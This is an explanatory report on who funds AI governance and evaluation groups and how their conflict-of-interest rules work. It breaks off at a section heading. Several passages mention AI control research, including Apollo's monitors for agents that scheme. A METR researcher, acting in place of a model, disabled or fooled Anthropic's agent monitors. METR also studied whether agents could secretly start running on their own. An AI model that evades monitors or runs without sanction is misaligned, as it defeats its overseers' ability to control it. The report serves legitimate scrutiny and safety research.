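# Funding independence and conflict-of-interest rules in AI governance organizations

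## What counts as a conflict of interest in AI governance, and who pays for the work?

AI governance organizations are think tanks, research groups and evaluators that study how societies should control advanced AI and whether its developers act safely. Some write policy proposals for legislators. Others, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general systems and include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most of these organizations have little to sell to the public, so they depend on grants, contracts and gifts. Much of that money comes from AI companies or their investors, and critics argue that this funding shapes what the organizations study and conclude.

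A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or a job prospect, could bias a judgement that should serve another purpose, even if the judgement turns out to be unbiased. Bias is a distortion in the judgement itself, as when an evaluator interprets an ambiguous result more favourably than the evidence warrants. Capture occurs when a whole organization meant to study or check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests.

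Suppose an evaluator gets 40 percent of its income from one company and tests whether that company's new model can write working malware. Before the test, the evaluator publishes the pass mark: the model fails if it completes more than 10 of 50 tasks. It completes two. Any competent tester would have reported the same result, whoever paid. There was a conflict all along, because a count of 11 would have tempted the evaluator to find some fault in one of the tasks, but there was no bias. Now suppose another evaluator takes no company money, and its director has argued for years that such models are dangerous. On a count of ten, the director hunts for a reason to make it eleven. That is bias without a financial conflict. (The director's reputation is arguably a secondary interest too. Money is just the easiest interest for outsiders to see.)

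Most rules target conflicts of interest rather than bias because outsiders can observe a payment or a shareholding but can rarely observe bias directly, since they would have to know what an unbiased judge would have concluded. As a result, the rules sometimes forbid arrangements that would have done no harm.

### Three places where a conflict can sit

The obvious place to look for a conflict of interest is an organization's income. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for example, lists Apollo Research among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. The Forum is an industry body, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund with several philanthropies. Apollo's project was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and those four companies build AI agents.

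An individual can also have a conflict of interest, however their employer is funded. It can come from shares, consulting fees, family ties or the prospect of a future job. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from a senior research post at the field's largest funder to a role designing the character of Anthropic's model. Anyone who might later want to make such a move has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though the move is not improper in itself. Pay is part of the attraction. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that some of the people the grantmaker tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. He also mentions in a footnote that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient funds.

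An organization can also depend on an AI company through a donor whose wealth is partly in that company's shares. This is called indirect exposure, and it can exist even if the organization has never dealt with the company. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, were both early investors in Anthropic, so organizations that rely on their grants have this exposure.

A rule that covers one source of conflict doesn't address the others. An organization can refuse all company grants and still employ a researcher whose spouse owns stock in an AI developer, or get most of its budget from an investor in one.

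### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

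Single grants have grown accordingly. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Coefficient has also shortened its approval process, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. This makes approvals faster, but it also gives either person's personal ties more influence than they would have in a committee.

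The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant-seekers and donors, compares the main philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The table shows the six largest funders by expected giving in 2026 and omits smaller and newer funds.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
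| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Donors whom Longview advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

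The digest's $400 million for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million, probably because it includes a wider set of grants. Coefficient supplied roughly 70 percent of the total from all funders in the digest in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026. The 2026 share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which extrapolates a full year from the growth of a running total on Longview's website up to June. There are firmer figures for Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, which raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations.

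Unlike an ordinary foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits outside "recommenders" to assess applications and propose how Tallinn should divide the money. This spreads the judgement over many people, although the money is still Tallinn's. Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, when Tallinn was to give $34.92 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the AI share at about $29 million. The fund plans to distribute between $20 million and $40 million for 2026.

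Older foundations came to AI governance with different concerns, chiefly labour, civil rights and democracy. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, founded a joint initiative called Humanity AI, which pledged $500 million (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The first pooled grants followed in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organizations, among them the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Those ten grants total $5 million, less than a tenth of Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI.

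Government money can sometimes free researchers from depending on companies or their investors, but governments also pool their funds with industry. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release of February 2026, puts the programme's budget at over £27 million. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Researchers in the programme receive their grants from a government institute, but some of the programme's money comes from AI companies.

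Companies also give directly. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 projects by independent organizations, to test and build on policy ideas that OpenAI proposed. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit whose wealth is its stake in the company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and expects to put $25 billion into that field and the life sciences in the years ahead. He also wants to see independent institutions that evaluate model safety. If the foundation pays for them, OpenAI's largest nonprofit shareholder will be funding the people who assess OpenAI.

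Some support is given in kind, including free model use (as tokens or credits), computing power and special access. Anthropic's fellows programme gives outside researchers funding, mentorship and computing resources, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026), and other large developers run fellowships or academic partnerships. Such support is hard to price, but it isn't trivial. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, so a group that gets its computing from a developer saves a meaningful expense. Special access may matter more, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, while a grant can be replaced by one from another funder.

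### The charge that companies buy favourable research

The older of the two capture charges is that technology companies use their money to get the research they want. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes this charge by comparing them with the tobacco industry. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, that industry's covert effort to recruit friendly scientists. The paper identifies four purposes that tobacco money served in universities: improving the industry's image, influencing university decisions, steering the questions scientists asked, and finding sympathetic academics. It then looks for a counterpart to each in the conduct of large technology companies.

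The third purpose is the most instructive because it requires no false results. By 1986 the industry's Council for Tobacco Research could cite more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and published CVs of 267 research faculty in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 technology companies. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. Among faculty who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58 percent). It rose to 32 out of 33 when they included graduate funding and past employment, including internships. They also examined 17 position papers on AI's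 social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had at least one author with a financial tie.

These percentages leave out people whose funding is unknown. The 19 who had received company money are 39 percent of all 49 faculty who wrote on ethics. Among all faculty working on AI with known funding, 48 of 83 had received company money, which is also 58 percent, so the ethics researchers were no more likely to have it than AI faculty in general. This pattern is at least as consistent with companies funding AI research generally as with companies trying to win over their critics.

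The survey also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, so it could count conflicts but not detect bias. Abdalla and Abdalla concede much of this. They do not claim that the companies intended to distort research, because litigation had opened the tobacco industry's files but not those of technology firms, and they warn against generalizing from four elite universities. They argue that money shifts research through ordinary incentives, without anyone planning it. This seems plausible, but the survey gives it only indirect support. As they also observed, critical research is still nearly impossible when companies guard their systems as trade secrets, so researchers must accept a conflict to get access at all.

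### The charge that investors fund the watchdogs

The newer charge became prominent in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that outside evaluators assess the company's models and had named METR as a candidate. Kevin Bass (2026) argued in a post on X that METR depends on Anthropic's success. He wrote that Good Ventures is the dominant funder of the network around METR and holds Anthropic stock that grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, so METR's funders would have less money if Anthropic failed. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative paper. The Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group, added in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that investors in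 the laboratories support the institutions that assess them, and that philanthropists also pay for journalism about AI's dangers.

Bass goes further and says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which confuses a donor's holdings with an organization's income. METR's stated policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It could still benefit from a lenient report if the report raised Anthropic's share price, which would increase a foundation's assets and then METR's budget. That incentive is weaker than a fee, but it should be addressed when a single portfolio funds so much of the field.

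Critics who say the donors' shares make grantees protective of Anthropic also complain that the grantees constantly raise alarm, when protective grantees would be expected to write reassuring reports. Bass answers that alarm helps the company by advertising the power of its models and encouraging rules that would favour it. That may be true, but if reassuring and alarming reports both count as evidence of capture, no report could count against it. A fairer test would be whether groups with indirect financial exposure to Anthropic treat it more gently than they treat OpenAI or Google on the same evidence.

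The Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists placed in newsrooms, told the Washington Examiner for an earlier article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that its funders have no editorial control. That partly answers the accusation, but it leaves open how donors' priorities affect which subjects get a reporter, the mechanism Abdalla and Abdalla worried about.

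Defenders of the safety groups also point to who funds the attacks. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors put more than $180 million into the industry's super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, and dark money groups do so without naming their donors. Nathan Leamer, a prominent critic of "AI doomerism", runs Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of an industry super PAC. A Pixel Envy blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, quotes Leamer's attack from a *New York Post* article about safety donors and calls that article deceptive.

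The counter-charge is fair against Leamer's group, but applying it to Bass or the *Examiner* would require separate evidence about their funding. Anthropic is also among the donors that the Campaign Legal Center names. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google once responded to criticism in the same way, dismissing research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it. A critic's funding is a good reason to check the critic's figures, such as the claim that Good Ventures holds billions in Anthropic shares, but it can't show that they are wrong.

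### The safeguards

Organizations that want to limit these conflicts have six main options:

- Refuse: take no money from AI companies, or from others with a stake in the findings.
- Set terms: accept the money, but fix payment and publication rights before the work begins.
- Cap: limit the share of income that may come from any one donor.
- Diversify: find funders whose wealth does not depend on the same companies.
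- Disclose: publish donors, amounts and personal ties where readers will see them.
- Recuse: keep people with a conflict out of the decisions and studies it affects.

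## Which organizations refuse money from AI companies, and what does the refusal cover?

Five organizations that study or check AI developers decline the developers' money: the AI Now Institute, GovAI, IAPS, METR and AVERI. AI Now turns down every corporate donor, while AVERI turns down only the developers of frontier models. METR and AVERI accept free use of models from companies whose money they decline.

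### The five refusals

The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and the power of large technology firms. It says it has refused money from all corporations, including technology companies, since mid-2022, when it was already an independent organization. Its money comes from foundations, which generally do not earmark it for particular projects. Earmarking would let a funder choose what the institute studies, even if the researchers were free to reach their own conclusions.

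The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches AI policy and trains people to work in the field. It "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", and promises to turn down any donation it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. GovAI published that statement in 2024 or earlier, when it still operated under Effective Ventures, a charity whose trustees had final authority over it. The refusal covered donations but not advisory roles. Allan Dafoe, who chaired GovAI's advisory board at the time, also led long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI required people with strong conflicts of interest to stay out of the relevant decision and offer no opinion on it.

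GovAI has since changed its legal structure and now consists of a US parent organization with a UK subsidiary, according to its *Privacy Policy* (updated July 2026). GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its first full year of independence and lists five directors, none of whom currently holds a post at an AI company. The funders it names are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many donors who gave through two online platforms. The report does not restate GovAI's refusal. GovAI seems to have continued the practice under its new board, but its only written statement of the refusal dates from before these changes.

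The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has the plainest rule. As of April 2026, it accepts no funding from for-profit organizations and relies solely on nonprofit philanthropies and individual donors. Like GovAI, it also refuses any funding it believes might compromise its independence. Its fiscal sponsor is another think tank, Rethink Priorities. IAPS operates under Rethink Priorities' legal status and answers to its board, and Rethink Priorities also runs IAPS's operations. IAPS states the rule only for itself, so anyone who wants to know whether company money supports those shared operations would have to check the sponsor's funding too.

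METR reports that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". It lives on donations, apart from a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. It also bars gifts "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, a restriction that was in force in December 2026 according to METR's *Why donate?*

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes independent audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched it publicly in January 2026. Its refusal is the least well documented of the five. The most direct statement is in a summary of an interview with Brundage, TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), which reports that AVERI accepts API credits (prepaid use of a model through its programming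 interface) but no cash from frontier developers. Brundage's own *The Launch of AVERI* names no frontier developer among the donors but doesn't state a rule against such gifts. It mentions offers of credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, while the interview summary puts the number of companies at six.

The table compares the five. "Not stated" means that the organization's description of its funding leaves the matter open.

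| | Company cash | Paid contracts | Employee gifts | Free tokens | Special access | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Refuses all corporate donors | Not stated | Not stated; foundations provide its current funding | Not stated | Not stated | Current practice |
| GovAI | Refuses donations from for-profit bodies | Not stated | Not stated; takes individual gifts | Not stated | Not stated | Current practice |
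| IAPS | Refuses all for-profit bodies | "Funding" appears to include them | Not stated; takes individual gifts | Not stated | Not stated | Worded as a standing rule |
| METR | None accepted from AI companies | One, with the European AI Office | Barred for frontier companies | Accepts them | Has it at several companies | A record for cash, a bar for employee gifts |
| AVERI | Reportedly none from frontier developers | Not stated | Takes them from non-executives | Accepts them | Plans pilot audits with companies | Reported practice |

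### Whose money, and what kind

Small differences in wording change what these rules exclude. GovAI refuses "donations", which don't include consulting fees. This has some practical relevance because GovAI advises frontier companies. In 2025 its researchers gave them feedback on their safety frameworks, which set out what risks a developer would treat as unacceptable and how it will avoid them. Nothing in GovAI's annual report suggests that the companies paid for this, but a ban on donations would not have prevented payment. IAPS refuses "funding", which would normally include fees. So would "money from industry", which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) rules out in *Support Us*.

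In an earlier appeal for donations, METR wrote that it had not accepted payment from frontier laboratories "for running evaluations", which left open whether it might take a grant for something else. Its present statement is broader and covers any funding from AI companies. Apollo Research does accept payment from developers.

These policies also leave unclear who counts as a company. Read literally, a rule against money from for-profit organizations would let GovAI or IAPS take grants from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds a stake in OpenAI. METR's phrase "AI companies" is similarly unclear. All three might well refuse such grants. GovAI and IAPS could cite their promise to turn down compromising money, but they would then be judging the particular grant, which a fixed rule was supposed to avoid. The foundation's giving is growing quickly, so they may soon have to decide. Funds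 that mix public and company money, such as the UK's Alignment Project, raise the same difficulty.

AVERI's refusal is narrower still, since it covers only companies that develop frontier models. One of its donors is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Insurers do need accurate estimates of risk, which TBPN Digest presents as an advantage, but this one also writes standards for AI systems. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports Brundage's statement that the insurer values audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. AVERI wants to make audits universal, and a company that writes standards and sells insurance could profit if AVERI succeeds. AVERI discloses the donor, whose interest could bias it in a different direction than a developer's would, but the insurer still has a commercial interest in AVERI's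 conclusions.

### Gifts from employees

The groups disagree about whether to accept private donations from AI company employees. METR used to accept gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts none from employees of frontier companies. AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees who are not executives. Encode, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, has a similar policy. It refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier companies, but has received gifts from rank-and-file employees at every frontier company, according to Encode's *Donate*.

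The case for accepting such gifts is that employees often disagree with their employers. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI's employee donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Encode likewise reports that its donors from the AI industry want the industry regulated. Some independent evidence supports this. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it.

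But employees often own shares in the company, so a damaging report could cost them money even if they are sincere. The line between executives and other staff is also hard to draw. The head of a safety team might have no executive title and still have a strong interest in what an evaluator writes about that team's work. METR's total ban makes these judgements unnecessary. Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could get around the rule by giving through a donor-advised fund, as many wealthy people do. A charity legally owns the money in such a fund, and the donor recommends where it should go.

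Even METR's ban would apparently allow a donation from someone who left a frontier company last month with a large shareholding, because the ban applies to employees. Extending it to all former employees would close that gap, but it would also exclude people who quit in protest.

### Free tokens

AI developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Their prices are public, so anyone can work out what free tokens are worth. If an evaluator runs 200 tasks ten times each, and each run uses two million free tokens with a list price of $10 per million, the company has given it $40,000 worth of service. If the evaluator tests ten models a year this way, the gift is worth $400,000, enough to employ a well-paid researcher.

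METR discloses this support in the same sentence in which it says it has taken no company funding, acknowledging "significant free tokens", and it has named free model access as one of its conflicting incentives. But it gives no value for the tokens there, so readers can't tell whether they are worth 1 percent of its budget or 20. The ARC Prize Foundation classifies this kind of support differently. The nonprofit runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test how well AI systems reason about unfamiliar problems. It takes donations from AI laboratories and counts credits for model use or computing as donations in kind, according to its *ARC Prize Verified*. By that definition, METR and AVERI both accept donations from AI companies.

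That would be too harsh for some of the tokens. METR needs tokens to test a developer's model, and nobody thinks a financial auditor should pay to see a client's accounts. Charging for access would also let a company make scrutiny of its own models expensive. According to Kahn, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access.

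However, METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. These tokens are much closer to cash because using them for work such as writing software saves METR money it would otherwise have to raise, whether or not it is testing the model. An evaluator could keep free testing and remove most of the conflict by paying list price for all other use. At the least, it could publish the value of the two kinds of use separately.

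### Access that a company can withdraw

Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than tokens, and METR's most important recent work depended on it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits this access, along with the breadth of the analysis, for conclusions that didn't need the caveats of earlier projects. Any of the four companies could weaken METR's next assessment of the industry by declining to take part, even though no payment is involved.

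Anthropic's relationship with METR has since become closer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some redactions are reasonable, such as when a finding would help someone attack the company's systems. But refusing a company's money doesn't prevent it from having influence through access and redaction rights.

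Some evidence suggests that critical findings do not end evaluators' access. For the Frontier Risk Report, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR published the result, and a few months later Anthropic took in the larger team. But METR also concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. A report that threatened the launch of a valuable product would be a harder test, and a single friendly response from Anthropic can't show how other companies would behave.

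A legal duty to provide access, like the one the EU code points towards, would make access less of a favour. It would help most if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, because otherwise a company could meet the duty and still prefer testers who had been lenient in the past.

### What "currently" promises

AI Now and GovAI both describe what they "currently" do about funding. It is honest of them to avoid a promise they may be unable to keep, but donors and readers have no assurance that they will do the same next year.

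When GovAI launched, a commenter on the launch post welcomed its statement that it did not currently accept funding from private companies. The commenter also asked for a policy ruling out such funding in future, because the possibility of later funding from a company can create a conflict of interest. For example, a think tank that takes no company money today might have two years of grants left and no obvious successor to its main donor. Its director may hesitate to publish a harsh report on the one company rich enough to fund it after that.

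The commenter also saw a weakness in the promise to refuse compromising money, which GovAI still makes and IAPS makes in similar words. It will often be unclear whether a donation would compromise an organization's work, and the people deciding will be tempted to take it. The commenter suggested requiring every board member to approve money from outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied GovAI's early funding. This would have made it harder to accept compromising money from outside the movement, but money from inside it would have been checked less. That looks less safe now that some of the movement's largest donors own shares in AI companies.

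A standing ban would reduce the director's temptation in the example but not remove it, because the board that adopts a ban can also repeal it. A mandatory delay would probably reduce it more. If an organization bound itself to announce any change of policy and then wait two years before accepting company money, that money could not arrive in time to cover a sudden shortfall, so the director would have little reason to soften a report in the hope of getting it.

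Funding rules can change, as they did when METR tightened its rule on employee gifts. The old terms now matter only to someone who reads the earlier appeal. An organization that relaxed its rule by editing a web page might attract just as little notice.

### What refusal costs

Company money would help an evaluator mainly by letting it hire people the companies also want. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, has said that METR competes directly with the laboratories for talent. In the appeal mentioned above, METR explained that it must judge the companies' own arguments that their models are safe, and that these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models and built the safeguards. People who can follow such details could usually work at a frontier company instead. METR has to pay them out of donations, and the appeal acknowledged that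 fundraising limited its hiring to some degree as industry pay rose sharply.

METR offers high salaries for a nonprofit. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". In August 2026 its best-paid vacancy offered up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on Barnes's interview with Business Insider. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. That amount would pay nine people at the top salary, with little left for anything else. Even if METR matches the labs' base salaries, it can't match their whole offer, because a nonprofit has no shares to give.

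The cost per person is lower for groups that can hire from a wider pool. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, when its full-time staff grew from about 30 to 40. That is roughly $340,000 per person, and the total also covered 81 fellows on three-month placements and fitting out a new office. AVERI sought $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, and that the companies facing audits often hire away people with the skills to conduct them.

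By August 2026, METR could now raise the money it needed, but a shortage of qualified people was holding it back, Barnes told Business Insider. It had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger. METR had already thanked its donors for making a round of hiring possible that spring.

This weakens a common argument for taking company money, that independent evaluation would be too small to matter without it. If METR can raise what it needs from donors and still can't find enough researchers, fees from developers would add little, though even higher salaries might draw a few more people out of the companies. METR is an unusually favourable case, however, because it is the best-known evaluator in the field and donors seek it out. Companies may be the only ones offering to fund a new group with no reputation. Refusing company money also makes METR depend more on its donors, some of whom have stakes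 in AI companies.

METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research directions it considers most promising. A company that pays for tests will naturally want tests of the model it is about to release. METR's Frontier Risk Report instead examined what AI agents could do inside the companies, including whether they could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

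## Can an organization be paid by AI companies and stay independent?

Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI all charge AI companies for some of their work. Apollo tests models for scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy. All three have published rules to protect their findings from their clients, and they think charging a rich company is better than working for it for free.

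### The case for charging

A frontier company needs to know whether a new model is dangerous before releasing it, and it can afford to pay for the testing. When a donor-funded evaluator does that testing for free, donors cover part of the company's costs with money that could have funded research no company would buy. For this reason, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. It offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. Epoch AI similarly aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, according to *Funders*, its page listing donors and clients.

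Apollo Research generally asks to be paid "fair market value", following the model of larger, well-established industries (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It treats this as an interim arrangement until the field is mature enough for other ways of paying evaluators.

Apollo's history helps explain its position. Donors supported it early on, including with a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. But in an 18-month update, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it was still looking for donors to commit seven-figure sums every year, and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. Meanwhile, it was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. Fees also make an evaluator less dependent on donors.

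Fair market value is hard to determine, though, because few companies buy these assessments, few organizations sell them, and prices are rarely public. An evaluator that charges too little subsidizes the company, while one that charges too much in effect receives the difference as a gift, which outsiders would have trouble detecting.

### Apollo's four rules

Apollo refuses any work whose pay depends on the outcome. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it likewise never makes payment contingent on results when it hires outside assessors. It offers all of them compensation, through direct payment, API credits or both, but some decline it. The rule prevents a client from paying a bonus for a favorable report, but a client unhappy with the report can still pay in full and hire someone else next time.

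The second rule forbids "miscellaneous grants or investments" from any organization that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Otherwise a company could pay an ordinary fee for a test and later reward a lenient report with a large grant. But the wording doesn't rule out company money that arrives through an intermediary, such as Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund. Apollo doesn't evaluate the fund, but it evaluates models from some of the companies that finance it.

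Apollo also removes people from evaluations of companies in which it considers them to have a financial interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out why this matters: evaluators often recruit from AI companies, whose former staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. The paper also raises concerns about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Apollo's rule doesn't clearly cover assessors who hope to be hired by a company they are evaluating. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that its protocols for outside teams working in its offices now include "cool off periods" and conflict disclosures.

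Finally, Apollo turns down work that would result in its research being misrepresented. For example, a company might cite a narrow test as proof that its model is safe.

None of these rules gives Apollo control over publication. According to contract excerpts OpenAI has released, an assessor may publish research based on its work only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is reasonable, but the contract treats results from any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date as confidential. If an assessor found a model so dangerous that OpenAI shelved it, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding. The contract's terms are also confidential, which could prevent an assessor from disclosing its fee.

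### Investors and a product to sell

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its nonprofit fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. Macroscopic Ventures, one of the field's larger philanthropic funders, also invested and so has a stake in an evaluator. No frontier AI company was among the named investors, which is consistent with Apollo's second rule.

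Apollo is using the investment to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. One of these, Watcher, already handles trillions of tokens a month for companies that build agents and for multinational businesses, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Apollo said it would first pursue companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. Some of these could be companies whose models it evaluates, and the second rule doesn't clearly forbid selling to them, because a sale is neither a grant nor an investment. If a developer paid Apollo $300,000 for an evaluation and $2 million a year for monitoring software, Apollo would have a much stronger reason to avoid annoying the client, even if the evaluation fee itself were fair.

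Selling safeguards can also lead an evaluator to judge its own work. In its current assessment of OpenAI, Apollo is examining, among other things, whether the company's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against it. If those safeguards included Watcher, Apollo would be assessing its own product. Apollo began mixing such roles before it changed its corporate form. By May 2024, it was both testing for AI companies and advising one of them on the part of that company's safety policy that covered deceptive models. Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known warning about such arrangements, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing its accounts.

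Selling monitoring software to a wider market could bias Apollo in a different way. The software sells better when customers fear their AI agents, so Apollo might profit from alarming research about scheming. This wouldn't necessarily offset the temptation to be lenient with clients, because a firm could exaggerate the danger of AI agents in general while being gentle about a particular customer's model.

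Investors also expect an eventual return, often from the sale of the company, and AI developers are natural buyers of safety companies. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is another of OpenAI's outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the founders and investors of any such company might consider a possible sale when deciding how hard to criticize a potential buyer, even without an offer.

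Apollo has taken some precautions. It is keeping its product team separate from research, and it will still use philanthropic money for governance work and some of its research. An outside firm valued the intellectual property that the company bought from the nonprofit, so investors didn't get charity-funded work for free. Apollo has also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, it will have a second mission director. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes in either case, so the other directors could outvote them unless Apollo adds a veto or something similar. Apollo says it is still working on further mechanisms.

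Together, the product and the investors seem to threaten Apollo's independence more than its evaluation fees do. Apollo published its four rules two months before announcing the change, and they don't cover product customers or shareholders' interests. A limit on total income from any company it evaluates, including software sales, would address the most obvious gap.

### A cap, general support and a client list

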